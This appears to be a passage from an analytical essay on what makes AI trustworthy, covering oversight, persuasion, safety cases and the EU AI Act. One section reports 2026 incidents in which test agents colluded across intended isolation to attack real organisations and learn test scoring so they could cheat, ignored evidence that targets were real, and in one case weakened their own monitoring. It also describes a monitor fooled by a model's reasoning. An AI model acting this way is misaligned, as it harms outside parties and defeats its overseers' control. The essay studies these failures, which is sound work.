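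Some of this evidence may reflect a difference of values rather than error. A judge who detains someone the algorithm would release, for example, may be less willing to risk another crime. Treating people with the same score differently because of their race is harder to excuse. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of their algorithm's mistakes. So people can sometimes oversee algorithms well, but a government can't assume they will.

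Ineffective oversight can be worse than none if it makes a bad algorithm seem acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, partly because the judges kept their discretion. If judges can't tell when COMPAS is wrong, their discretion does little to protect defendants, and it shifts the blame for bad decisions from the vendor to the judge. Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify each algorithm in writing and provide evidence that any planned oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after public review and approval, so the safeguard would rely more on society's agency than on that of operators.

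Laboratory experiments from the same period were also discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

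| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI's help than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Creative tasks may be an exception, although the gain there was small enough that it could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems studied that combined people and AI, a person made the final decision, as oversight laws tend to require.

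Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis includes, show what may be going wrong. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. In the other, people identified birds in photographs. They scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. If the errors of the people and the AI had been independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27), and someone who always knew which to believe could have reached those figures. People came close with the birds but fell far short with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

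This is a serious problem for oversight because organisations usually adopt an AI when it outperforms their staff, and combining the two did most harm in those cases. The problem may have become more common since these experiments, as today's AI outperforms people at many more tasks. However, results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. They also measure typical performance, and an overseer who slightly lowers it might still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster.

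People may have done badly partly because the experiments gave them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants in any condition were told whether their answers were right. This feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. In those cases, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone if participants got feedback (g = 0.30), and worse if they didn't (g = −0.31). Perhaps people benefit from an explanation only if they can find out how often such explanations accompany bad advice.

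The positive figure comes from only 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the experiments compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. Feedback also isn't always enough, since the health professionals Choudhury and colleagues tested received it and still accepted many wrong recommendations. Hospitals often can't provide clear feedback. If a patient recovers on the ward, nobody knows whether she would have recovered faster in intensive care.

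Another option is to divide the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. This is the decide-to-delegate model on a small scale. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis tried it. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to show that the approach works.

All these experiments assume that the system does not interfere with the people overseeing it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity. People can't rely on a stop button that the system can disconnect.

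### Open and hidden persuasion

Users can lose agency even when no one overrules them, if a system manipulates them into changing their minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. On this view, a chatbot that convinces someone with good arguments has not reduced her agency, even if she changes her mind completely.

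AI is now more persuasive than the best people researchers could find. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and the researchers offered bonuses of £1,000. The AI was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

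The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages as short as theirs. An advantage of this kind makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. A reader can reject any single claim, but if claims arrive faster than she can check them, she is no longer really inspecting the reasons, even if the AI never lies.

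Most such studies ask people to have a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot that could search the web and write code, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

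Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion, which could easily be due to chance, and by about 21 points after the open conversation.

The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of the group, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. When it did come up, it was usually in passing. The sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many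 persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The comparison slightly understates the effect of hidden persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a hidden argument within a day of that survey, the effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, roughly three times the overall figure but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

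Velez and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions, whereas a company that wanted to change people's minds could also train a model specifically to persuade. But they chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, so they would expect hidden persuasion to have even less effect in a heated election. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in experiments has carried over to the real world. This is somewhat reassuring, although successful hidden persuasion would be hard to detect.

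Users' trust in a chatbot is a poor test of whether it respects their agency. People who used the secretly persuasive chatbot trusted it about as much as the others trusted the ordinary one, and sent it about as many messages. They were only slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The size of an effect also doesn't show whether a system wronged anyone. The open conversation changed many more minds, but people could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and could argue back. The hidden campaign had almost no effect, yet its chatbot posed as the users' assistant while targeting them for persuasion, though they had agreed to take part in a study and knew they might encounter persuasive material. Someone who cares only about outcomes will worry more about the open conversation, but concern for agency gives a reason to object to the hidden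 campaign even if it fails.

### Feeling more capable

Users can also become dependent on a system that nobody designed to manipulate them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. They asked participants to keep video diaries and interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. The interviews took place in 2025, before AI agents were widespread.

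Most participants felt that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. They used it to write emails, understand their own emotions or prepare for interviews, and one father used it to judge whether clinicians knew enough about his son's autism. This feeling often mattered more to them than the chatbot's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to make an investor presentation, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her in other ways, such as in leaving a religious cult.

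Beacock and colleagues conclude that ideas about trust based on a machine's reliability can't fully explain why people use chatbots. A medical student whose chatbot had given him a made-up figure along with some investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." He relied on the chatbot without trusting it when he thought it was worth the risk, much as Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walks to tell the time.

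People can feel more capable than they are. One participant caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Another wasted hours having a chatbot revise her emails because she assumed its writing must be better than hers. People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains, but they also used AI for more sensitive matters. One woman, who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, called her chatbot her "big sister". It may have helped her when nobody else did, but she would also have had more to lose than most if the company that ran it had changed or withdrawn it.

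The study can't show whether these people gained or lost abilities overall, because it relied on their own accounts and did not test their skills. It also included only daily users, which left out people who had tried chatbots and given up on them. Google funded the research. Still, the study shows why asking users whether AI empowers them is not enough. Someone who is losing a skill may feel more capable the whole time and notice the loss only when she has to manage without the system.

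### Does supervision show distrust?

Oversight seems an odd way to make AI trustworthy, because people usually check someone more closely when they trust them less. Some philosophers define trust as relying on something without monitoring it, and by that definition nobody would need to trust an AI that people fully supervised.

The people who check a system are often not the ones who need to trust it. A patient on a hospital ward can't examine the triage system, but if she knows that competent doctors check it sceptically and can overrule it, she has a better reason to trust its part in her care.

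The sociologist Piotr Sztompka described something similar in politics and called it the "paradox of democracy". Democracies assume that people in power may abuse it, so they hold regular elections, divide power between institutions and let citizens go to court. These safeguards are based on distrust, but they make it less risky for citizens to trust their governments.

The same reasoning applies to AI and to the people who oversee it. Overseers may be incompetent, overworked or too close to the vendor, so someone has to check them too. The imagined hospital might have to publish its reasons for using the triage system and evidence that its doctors can catch the system's mistakes. Outside auditors could examine the records of past decisions, and patients could appeal to someone who had not made the original decision. The hospital could change its auditors every few years so that none came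 to depend on its money. But these measures can conflict. New auditors are more independent, but they know less about the system than the people they replace.

Organised distrust justifies trust only if the checks work. Naomi Aoki found in 2021 that people initially trusted an AI system more if they heard that a human was in the loop. In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that oversight leads people to trust AI without good reason. If the doctor in the loop approves every score without reading it, the patient's confidence is unfounded, and she would be better off knowing that nobody is checking.

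Organised distrust may also lead people to trust the wrong thing. The patient might trust the hospital, its auditors and the courts while merely relying on the software. This may be all she needs for most practical purposes, but then the institutions, rather than the AI, deserve her trust.

### Handing decisions over for good

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both supported keeping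 humans in charge.

According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

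The best argument for letting AI decide is that people make many decisions badly. If an AI could allocate medicines or prevent wars much more successfully than any government, people who insisted on deciding for themselves would be responsible for much avoidable suffering. People don't think a doctor's wish to make her own diagnosis justifies letting patients die. The decide-to-delegate model also already accepts better results as a reason to delegate.

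But the model also requires that people can take decisions back, and superintelligent AI would make that much harder. People would struggle to judge whether its decisions were good, since they already have trouble overseeing systems that spot fake reviews better than they do. They would gradually forget how to manage without it. And if the AI controlled the police, the courts and the power supply, they might need its permission to switch it off. A society that handed over its government might therefore be unable to take it back, whereas a hospital that delegates too much can hire more nurses.

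Some people would object even if the AI governed well and never refused to step down. They value self-government for its own sake, just as many people would rather run their own lives imperfectly than have a wise guardian do it for them. Others would gladly accept such an AI if it saved enough lives. The two groups disagree about how much deciding for oneself is worth, so better evidence about AI won't settle the matter.

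Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks would allow most of the benefits of AI without people giving up power in general. Driving a car is clearly completing a task. Ranking patients for intensive care is harder to place, because software that does this completes a task but also applies a rule about whose life takes priority.

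## Is a trustworthy system simply a safe one?

People who would let an AI make decisions if doing so saved enough lives are judging it mainly by the harm it does or prevents. For them, a trustworthy system is a safe one. Hardly anything useful is free of risk, so they ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How engineers define safety

The first edition of ISO/IEC's guide to safety in technical standards defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". A later wording, freedom from risk that is not tolerable, appears in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a critique of current approaches to AI safety. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines *risk* (2013) as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and *tolerable risk* (2013) as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

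Researchers can estimate the probability and severity of harm. For example, they can count how often a triage system leaves patients who need intensive care on the ward, and measure how much worse those patients do. But no measurement of the system will show how much of this risk people ought to accept.

Whether a system is safe also depends on its use. Electropedia's entry *safety* (2023), written for systems that store electricity, notes that people should define intolerable risk case by case. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that there is no standard way to assess an AI's "general" safety. A language model may be safe for drafting letters but unsafe for calculating morphine doses, so asking whether it is safe, like asking whether it is trustworthy, requires specifying the use.

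### Two systems that cause equally many deaths

Suppose the imagined hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, and each has a 0.3% chance of dying because doctors misjudge who needs intensive care, which means 30 deaths a year on average. Two vendors each offer a system that would cut the number to 10. One system spreads the remaining risk evenly across patients. The other makes no fatal mistakes about most patients, but often misjudges the 100 who have a rare blood disorder.

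| | No AI | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death for each of 9,900 patients | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Risk of death for each of 100 patients with the disorder | 0.3% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected deaths among the 9,900 | 29.7 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Expected deaths among the 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Expected deaths in total | 30 | 10 | 10 |

A hospital that looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either system, and neither does a patient who doesn't know whether she has the disorder. She has a 1% chance of having it, and 1% of 10% is 0.1%, the same as her risk from the even system.

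Patients who know they have the disorder will see it differently. The even system makes everyone safer than before. The uneven one multiplies these patients' risk by more than thirty while removing everyone else's, and they could reasonably refuse to bear that. But if the uneven system caused eight deaths a year instead of ten, choosing the even system would mean two more deaths a year. The hospital would then have to decide whether sparing the 100 patients such a high risk justified the extra deaths, and it couldn't settle that with clinical data.

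Concentrated risk can be easier to avoid, as with car A and winding roads. If the hospital can identify the 100 patients, its doctors can assess them without the system, as they did before, and expected deaths fall to 0.3. This doesn't help if doctors usually discover the disorder only after a patient has died.

Risk can also be concentrated in time. A system with a 1% chance each year of a failure that kills 1,000 people causes an average of ten deaths a year, but it has about an 82% chance of running for 20 years without killing anyone. Many people would find it less acceptable than one that spreads the same average risk evenly, although its record would probably look better. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), unlikely but enormous harms, up to human extinction, are part of the reason the term "AI safety" became so prominent and broad.

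People also disagree about which errors are worse. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) describes a study by Kennedy and colleagues of algorithms that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The participants minded more when an algorithm wrongly predicted that someone would not reoffend than when it wrongly predicted that they would. Many criminal courts work on the opposite principle, that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The participants and the courts could therefore agree on how often each algorithm makes each kind of error and still disagree about which algorithm is safe enough.

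### Security, robustness and alignment

Writers on AI often use "safety" for properties that only contribute to it, such as security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, whereas security is usually about deliberate attacks. *The Conscience Fallacy* adds that people measure safety against the risk society will tolerate, but security against a policy that the system's owner writes. Safety work can also pause once the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change, but security work can't, because attackers keep adapting. The same paper argues that, by these definitions, much of what is called safety in AI companies' frameworks and in law is security, because it enforces limits that developers chose. Even if the hospital stopped every intruder from tampering with its triage scores, patients could still die because the scores were wrong.

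*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "robust" to describe a system that keeps behaving as intended in a wide range of circumstances, including when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes robustness as often necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, a triage system that had learned to keep patients on the ward whenever the unit was full might do so robustly, in every season and hospital.

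Alignment is harder to separate from safety. The *Singapore Consensus* says that in practice much AI safety research defines alignment as making AI behave as intended. But intended behaviour can be dangerous. If a company wants its delivery robots to be as fast as possible, a perfectly aligned robot may still run someone over. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) therefore argues that alignment is not part of safety, and that people must assess a system's risks even when the intentions are good.

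The second claim is right, but the first goes too far for capable agents. A triage program can only output scores, so its aims, if it has any, hardly matter. If an agent can send money or run commands on other computers, the probability of harm depends largely on what it is inclined to do. Anyone assessing that risk needs evidence about the agent's alignment as well as its robustness and security.

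### How a safety case works

In some dangerous industries, operators must argue in writing that an installation is safe enough before they run it. British law requires this of offshore oil platforms, for example. The document is called a safety case, and it connects evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the triage system might go like this:

1. The hospital states its claim. Used on adult wards, with a doctor confirming every score, the system will cause at most one avoidable death per 1,000 patients, and no group of patients will face more than twice the average risk.
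2. It lists what could go wrong. The system might score a very sick patient too low, stop working during a busy night, or get worse after an update.
3. For each hazard, it explains why the risk is low enough and gives evidence, such as a trial, a drill in which staff work without the system, or a rule that nobody installs an update before testing it.
4. It argues that these measures together support the claim, and says what would undermine it.
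5. An independent reviewer looks for missing hazards and weak steps.

A safety claim includes the system's stated use. If a hospital moved the system to a children's ward, the hospital would need a new safety case, even if the code had not changed.

Safety cases often go wrong in how they combine safeguards. Suppose the system scores one very sick patient in 100 too low, and a doctor who checks the scores misses one such error in 100. If the two failures are independent, the system and the doctor both miss only one very sick patient in 10,000. But doctors who see a reassuring score may stop looking for signs of danger. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, health professionals accepted half of the wrong recommendations. If doctors accepted half of the wrong scores, one very sick patient in 200 would be missed, which is 50 times as many.

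A safety case also can't establish what its risk limits should be. The hospital in the example chose one death per 1,000 patients and twice the average risk, and someone could object to either figure. Writing them down lets critics see exactly which limits the hospital used.

The developer of a powerful general-purpose model might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Anthropic publishes risk reports with arguments about such dangers, and outsiders have begun to review them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it doubted one step of the argument because it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that was supposed to give early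 warning.

A review's value depends on what the reviewers could see and were free to say. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They state that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is to their credit, but readers would have more reason for confidence if the company had no veto.

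### Does the AI Act confuse trustworthiness with acceptable risk?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned uses of AI that posed "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". Developers would have to show that a high-risk system met the requirements before selling it. Laux and colleagues, who examined the proposal with public services in mind, argue that it conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk.

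Their argument starts with the need for someone to judge what is acceptable. The proposal left this mainly to developers, who know their systems best but also profit from selling them. Many developers could either check their own systems or hire an outside body to do it. Those who hired one would choose and pay it, so it might be lenient to win more work. People a system made decisions about, such as benefit claimants, had no defined role.

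Laux and colleagues also hold that nobody can sensibly label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale. In their view, developers and institutions have to establish trustworthiness over time, through repeated checks, communication and accountability. Even when experts accept a risk, some people may have good reason for distrust. Groups that have suffered discrimination, for instance, may reasonably doubt credentials that satisfy everyone else.

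A newly qualified doctor may deserve trust before she has a track record, so the objection about time rests partly on confusing trustworthiness with evidence of it. But regulators need that evidence, so the objection still counts against a law that relied on a single assessment before sale.

A defender of the EU AI Act can point out that the version adopted in 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The proposal already contained similar duties. The defender can add that officials can't measure a company's goodwill, but they can require the company to look for hazards, reduce them and keep records. Most people can't judge medical software for themselves, just as they can't test a toaster's wiring. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes the Act as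 assigning "proxies of trustworthiness" on the basis of risk. High-risk systems that conform to the Act carry the CE mark, as toasters do, and public authorities oversee the certification behind it. A patient who relies on the mark therefore relies on that oversight as well as on the software.

This is a good defence of using risk to regulate AI. It is stronger because, as *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes, the Act sets no explicit goal for how far people should trust anyone. The Act can therefore regulate risk without a theory of trust, though its language about "trustworthy AI" implies that it does more.

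The defence doesn't settle who should judge whether a risk is acceptable. Lawmakers argued instead about how strict the standard should be. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the European Parliament wanted to consider which risks were reasonably acceptable. Taken literally, the Commission's wording could require a company to spend huge sums on removing a trivial risk. Parliament's wording avoids that, but people with different values will disagree about what is reasonable. The vendor of the uneven triage system could sincerely conclude that its risks were acceptable because it saved 20 lives a year, without asking any of the 100 patients who would bear them. If the system then received a CE mark, those patients could not tell from the mark that anyone had made that choice.

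### Safe but not trustworthy, and the reverse

A translation program that refused almost every text in case the translation offended someone would harm nobody, but people would be foolish to trust it with a translation. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, use a model in which trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence and integrity, and this program lacks the ability. Refusing can itself be unsafe in a triage system, since patients could die while it declined to score them, but the translator's refusals only waste people's time.

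Other systems are safe only because somebody has confined them. Visitors to a well-built zoo face little risk from the tigers, but they trust the zoo rather than the tigers. Similarly, an AI agent that would misuse any internet connection may be safe on a computer without one. Like the employer who treats women well only because he fears the law, it would behave badly if its circumstances changed.

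One could reply that the agent and its enclosure together make up a trustworthy system. Singh and Mayer similarly assess an AI together with the organisation that uses it, because benevolence and integrity depend on both. This reply works as long as the agent stays in its enclosure. An owner considering connecting the agent to the internet needs to know what it will do there, and the enclosure's good record doesn't show that.

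A surgeon may lose one patient in five and still deserve complete trust, if four in five would have died without the operation. Under the engineering definition, her risk is acceptable because the alternative is worse and her patients, knowing the odds, agreed to it. Her case is therefore consistent with the claim that trustworthy agents impose only acceptable risks, even though she may seem trustworthy without being safe. It also shows that a death rate means little until one knows what would have happened otherwise and who consented.

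A dishonest colleague is a harder case. Suppose he has the same skill, the same kinds of patients and the same death rate, but tells everyone that the operation is routine. His patients would have agreed to it anyway, so the lie causes no deaths. If harm means death and injury, the two surgeons are equally safe, yet only the honest one deserves her patients' trust. We could still equate safety with trustworthiness if we counted deception as a harm. But if "safety" also covers honesty, respect and fairness, calling a trustworthy system safe adds little to calling it trustworthy.

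### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into real organisations' systems. In July, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and most of those that joined did so to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

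The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. They relied heavily on AI to search the very long transcripts, so they may have missed some cases.

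Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The company at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models were also at fault because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

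For part of the evidence, researchers replayed the most serious incident, restarting the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, at various points and altering what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the signs that the systems were real were unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

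Safety explains what was wrong with how these tests were set up. They exposed outsiders to risk without their consent, and they ran Anthropic's models without the safeguards that come with its released products. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A good safety case would also have covered what would happen if the isolation failed, which would have depended on how the models behaved.

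The other conceptions identify different failures. Anthropic had not predicted such serious misbehaviour from its pre-release checks, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. With better foresight, it could have taken more precautions, but the models would not have behaved any better.

Poor explanations made the problem harder to recognise. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One of its monitoring programs had the same weakness. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was also given the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it was given only the actions.

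The human agency conception explains why the agents' actions were wrong regardless of the damage they did. The owners of the systems had not let the agents in, and the agents gave the people running the tests no chance to object. Some of OpenAI's agents asked for permission, but only from each other. Wijk and colleagues describe one that proposed to the other agents that it email a researcher for access to private data, and dropped the idea when one of them objected.

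Repairing the isolation would make tests like these safer without making the models more trustworthy. Anthropic accepts that its models should behave well even when other protections fail. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not show what these models would do on the real internet.

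Failed isolation can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. No barrier had failed in that test, because the UK AI Security Institute, which ran it, had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

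## When do the four requirements conflict?

The AI systems behind the break-ins of 2026 fell short on predictability, explicability, human agency and safety all at once. Cases like these may suggest that a system meets either all four requirements or none, in which case the requirements could hardly conflict. One way to check is to look for a system that meets one requirement and fails the other three.

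### Can a system meet only one requirement?

The examples only have to be possible, so some of them are far-fetched.

A system can be predictable without being explicable, safe or under human control. For example, a hospital might use a program that moves patients between wards automatically, whose vendor went bankrupt and left no way to explain or stop it. Staff know from years of records that the program always leaves patients with kidney failure on the ordinary ward, where many of them die. They can foresee these deaths but can't explain or prevent them, and nobody is accountable for the program.

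A compulsory lottery could be explicable without being predictable, safe or respectful of human agency. A hospital director orders that a random-number machine will allocate the intensive-care beds and that no doctor may change the result. Everyone understands how the lottery works, and the director answers for it. But nobody can foresee who will get a bed, and someone with a broken finger is as likely to get one as someone with sepsis. The example is imperfect because holding the director to account is fair only if she chose the lottery, which means she had the power to decide even though the doctors and patients did not.

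Human agency is harder to separate from the other requirements. A daredevil flies alone in an aircraft steered by software that someone posted anonymously online. Nobody understands the software or can tell when it will fail, and about one flight in ten has ended in a fatal crash. She knows this and chooses to fly anyway. She can take the controls whenever she likes, though often too late to help. She has exercised her agency, but no regulator would call the risk acceptable. Her agency still depends on knowing how little anyone understands the software. If someone had told her that the aircraft was safe, she would have had the same controls, but her choice would not have been informed.

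A system can be safe without being predictable, explicable or under human control. For example, a shop's music player might never play loudly enough to hurt anyone, even though nobody can switch it off, explain why it picks its songs or predict whether they will like the next one. The player is still predictable in one respect, because a forecast that it will injure nobody will always be right. Someone who counts the loss of control as a harm would deny that the player is safe.

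Apart from these overlaps, the four requirements are separate, and evidence that a system meets one of them says little about the rest.

### Why requirements conflict

Requirements can be separate without conflicting. A light bicycle need not be strong, but a manufacturer with good materials and enough money can make one that is both. With poor materials or a small budget, the manufacturer has to choose. Other requirements conflict regardless of materials or budget, such as having exactly two wheels and having exactly three.

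The four requirements can conflict for three reasons. Sometimes two requirements contradict each other in concept, so meeting one means failing the other. Sometimes they conflict only because of today's methods. And sometimes they are compatible, but an organisation has the money, time or attention for only one.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, argue that principles for AI are too general to guide anyone until people study where they conflict. They distinguish apparent, contingent and fundamental tensions. In a longer report for the Nuffield Foundation, the same team describes false dilemmas, dilemmas in practice and true dilemmas. They illustrate a true dilemma with the Greek tragedy of Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. A company may be facing a false dilemma if it claims it must sacrifice its customers'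 privacy without having looked for another way.

The team counts a lack of time or resources as one cause of dilemmas in practice. A shortage of money calls for a bigger budget, whereas research may overcome the limits of today's methods. If the requirements themselves contradict each other, neither money nor research will help, and someone has to choose which requirement to put first.

Banks often face shortages of this kind. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, including developers, executives and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites, and saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was. Cost and speed then limited what was feasible. For example, calculating exactly how much each input contributed to a result can take too long when a bank must decide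 within moments whether a payment is fraudulent. A bank with enough computing power might be able to finish the calculation in time.

| Pair | Conflict | Case | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability and explicability | Forecasting errors and finding their causes are different jobs | A hospital's only analyst has a month either to build a model that predicts the triage system's errors or to find out why it makes them | Competition for attention |
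| Predictability and human agency | When people can overrule a system, results are harder to foresee | Two doctors see the same score for similar patients, and only one overrules it | Today's methods |
| Predictability and safety | Opponents can exploit a system they can predict | Smugglers learn which containers a customs AI selects for searching | Contradiction, but only if everyone must be able to predict the system |
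| Explicability and human agency | An explanation can lead people to accept advice without judging it | In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people accept more advice, right or wrong | Today's methods |
| Explicability and safety | The most accurate model may be too complex to follow | A hospital chooses between a readable model for detecting strokes and an opaque one that misses fewer | Mostly today's methods |
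| Human agency and safety | The power to overrule a system includes the power to do so wrongly | A doctor overrules a correct score and the patient dies | Partly a contradiction |

The hospital's analyst has to choose because many explanations are not good guides to a system's future behaviour. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that an explanation constructed by watching a system from outside may fit every decision so far and still be wrong about new cases. An explanation taken from the process that made the decision would be a better guide, but users may be unable to tell which kind they have.

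Free choices can be predictable. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his routine, even though he was free to stay in bed. Similarly, a hospital might learn to predict many of its doctors' overrides of an AI system by studying past ones.

The customs officials can avoid their conflict by specifying who needs to predict what. If their AI picks some containers to search at random, smugglers cannot guess which ones, but the officials can still estimate how much contraband it will find.

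Explanations can threaten agency even when they please people. Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot surprises its user, it may be better to give her an explanation she is likely to accept than the true one, as long as it plausibly fits what the robot does. For accident investigations, they insist on the true explanation. A false explanation might make the robot more pleasant to live with, but the user would then be relying on it to decide whether to keep the robot.

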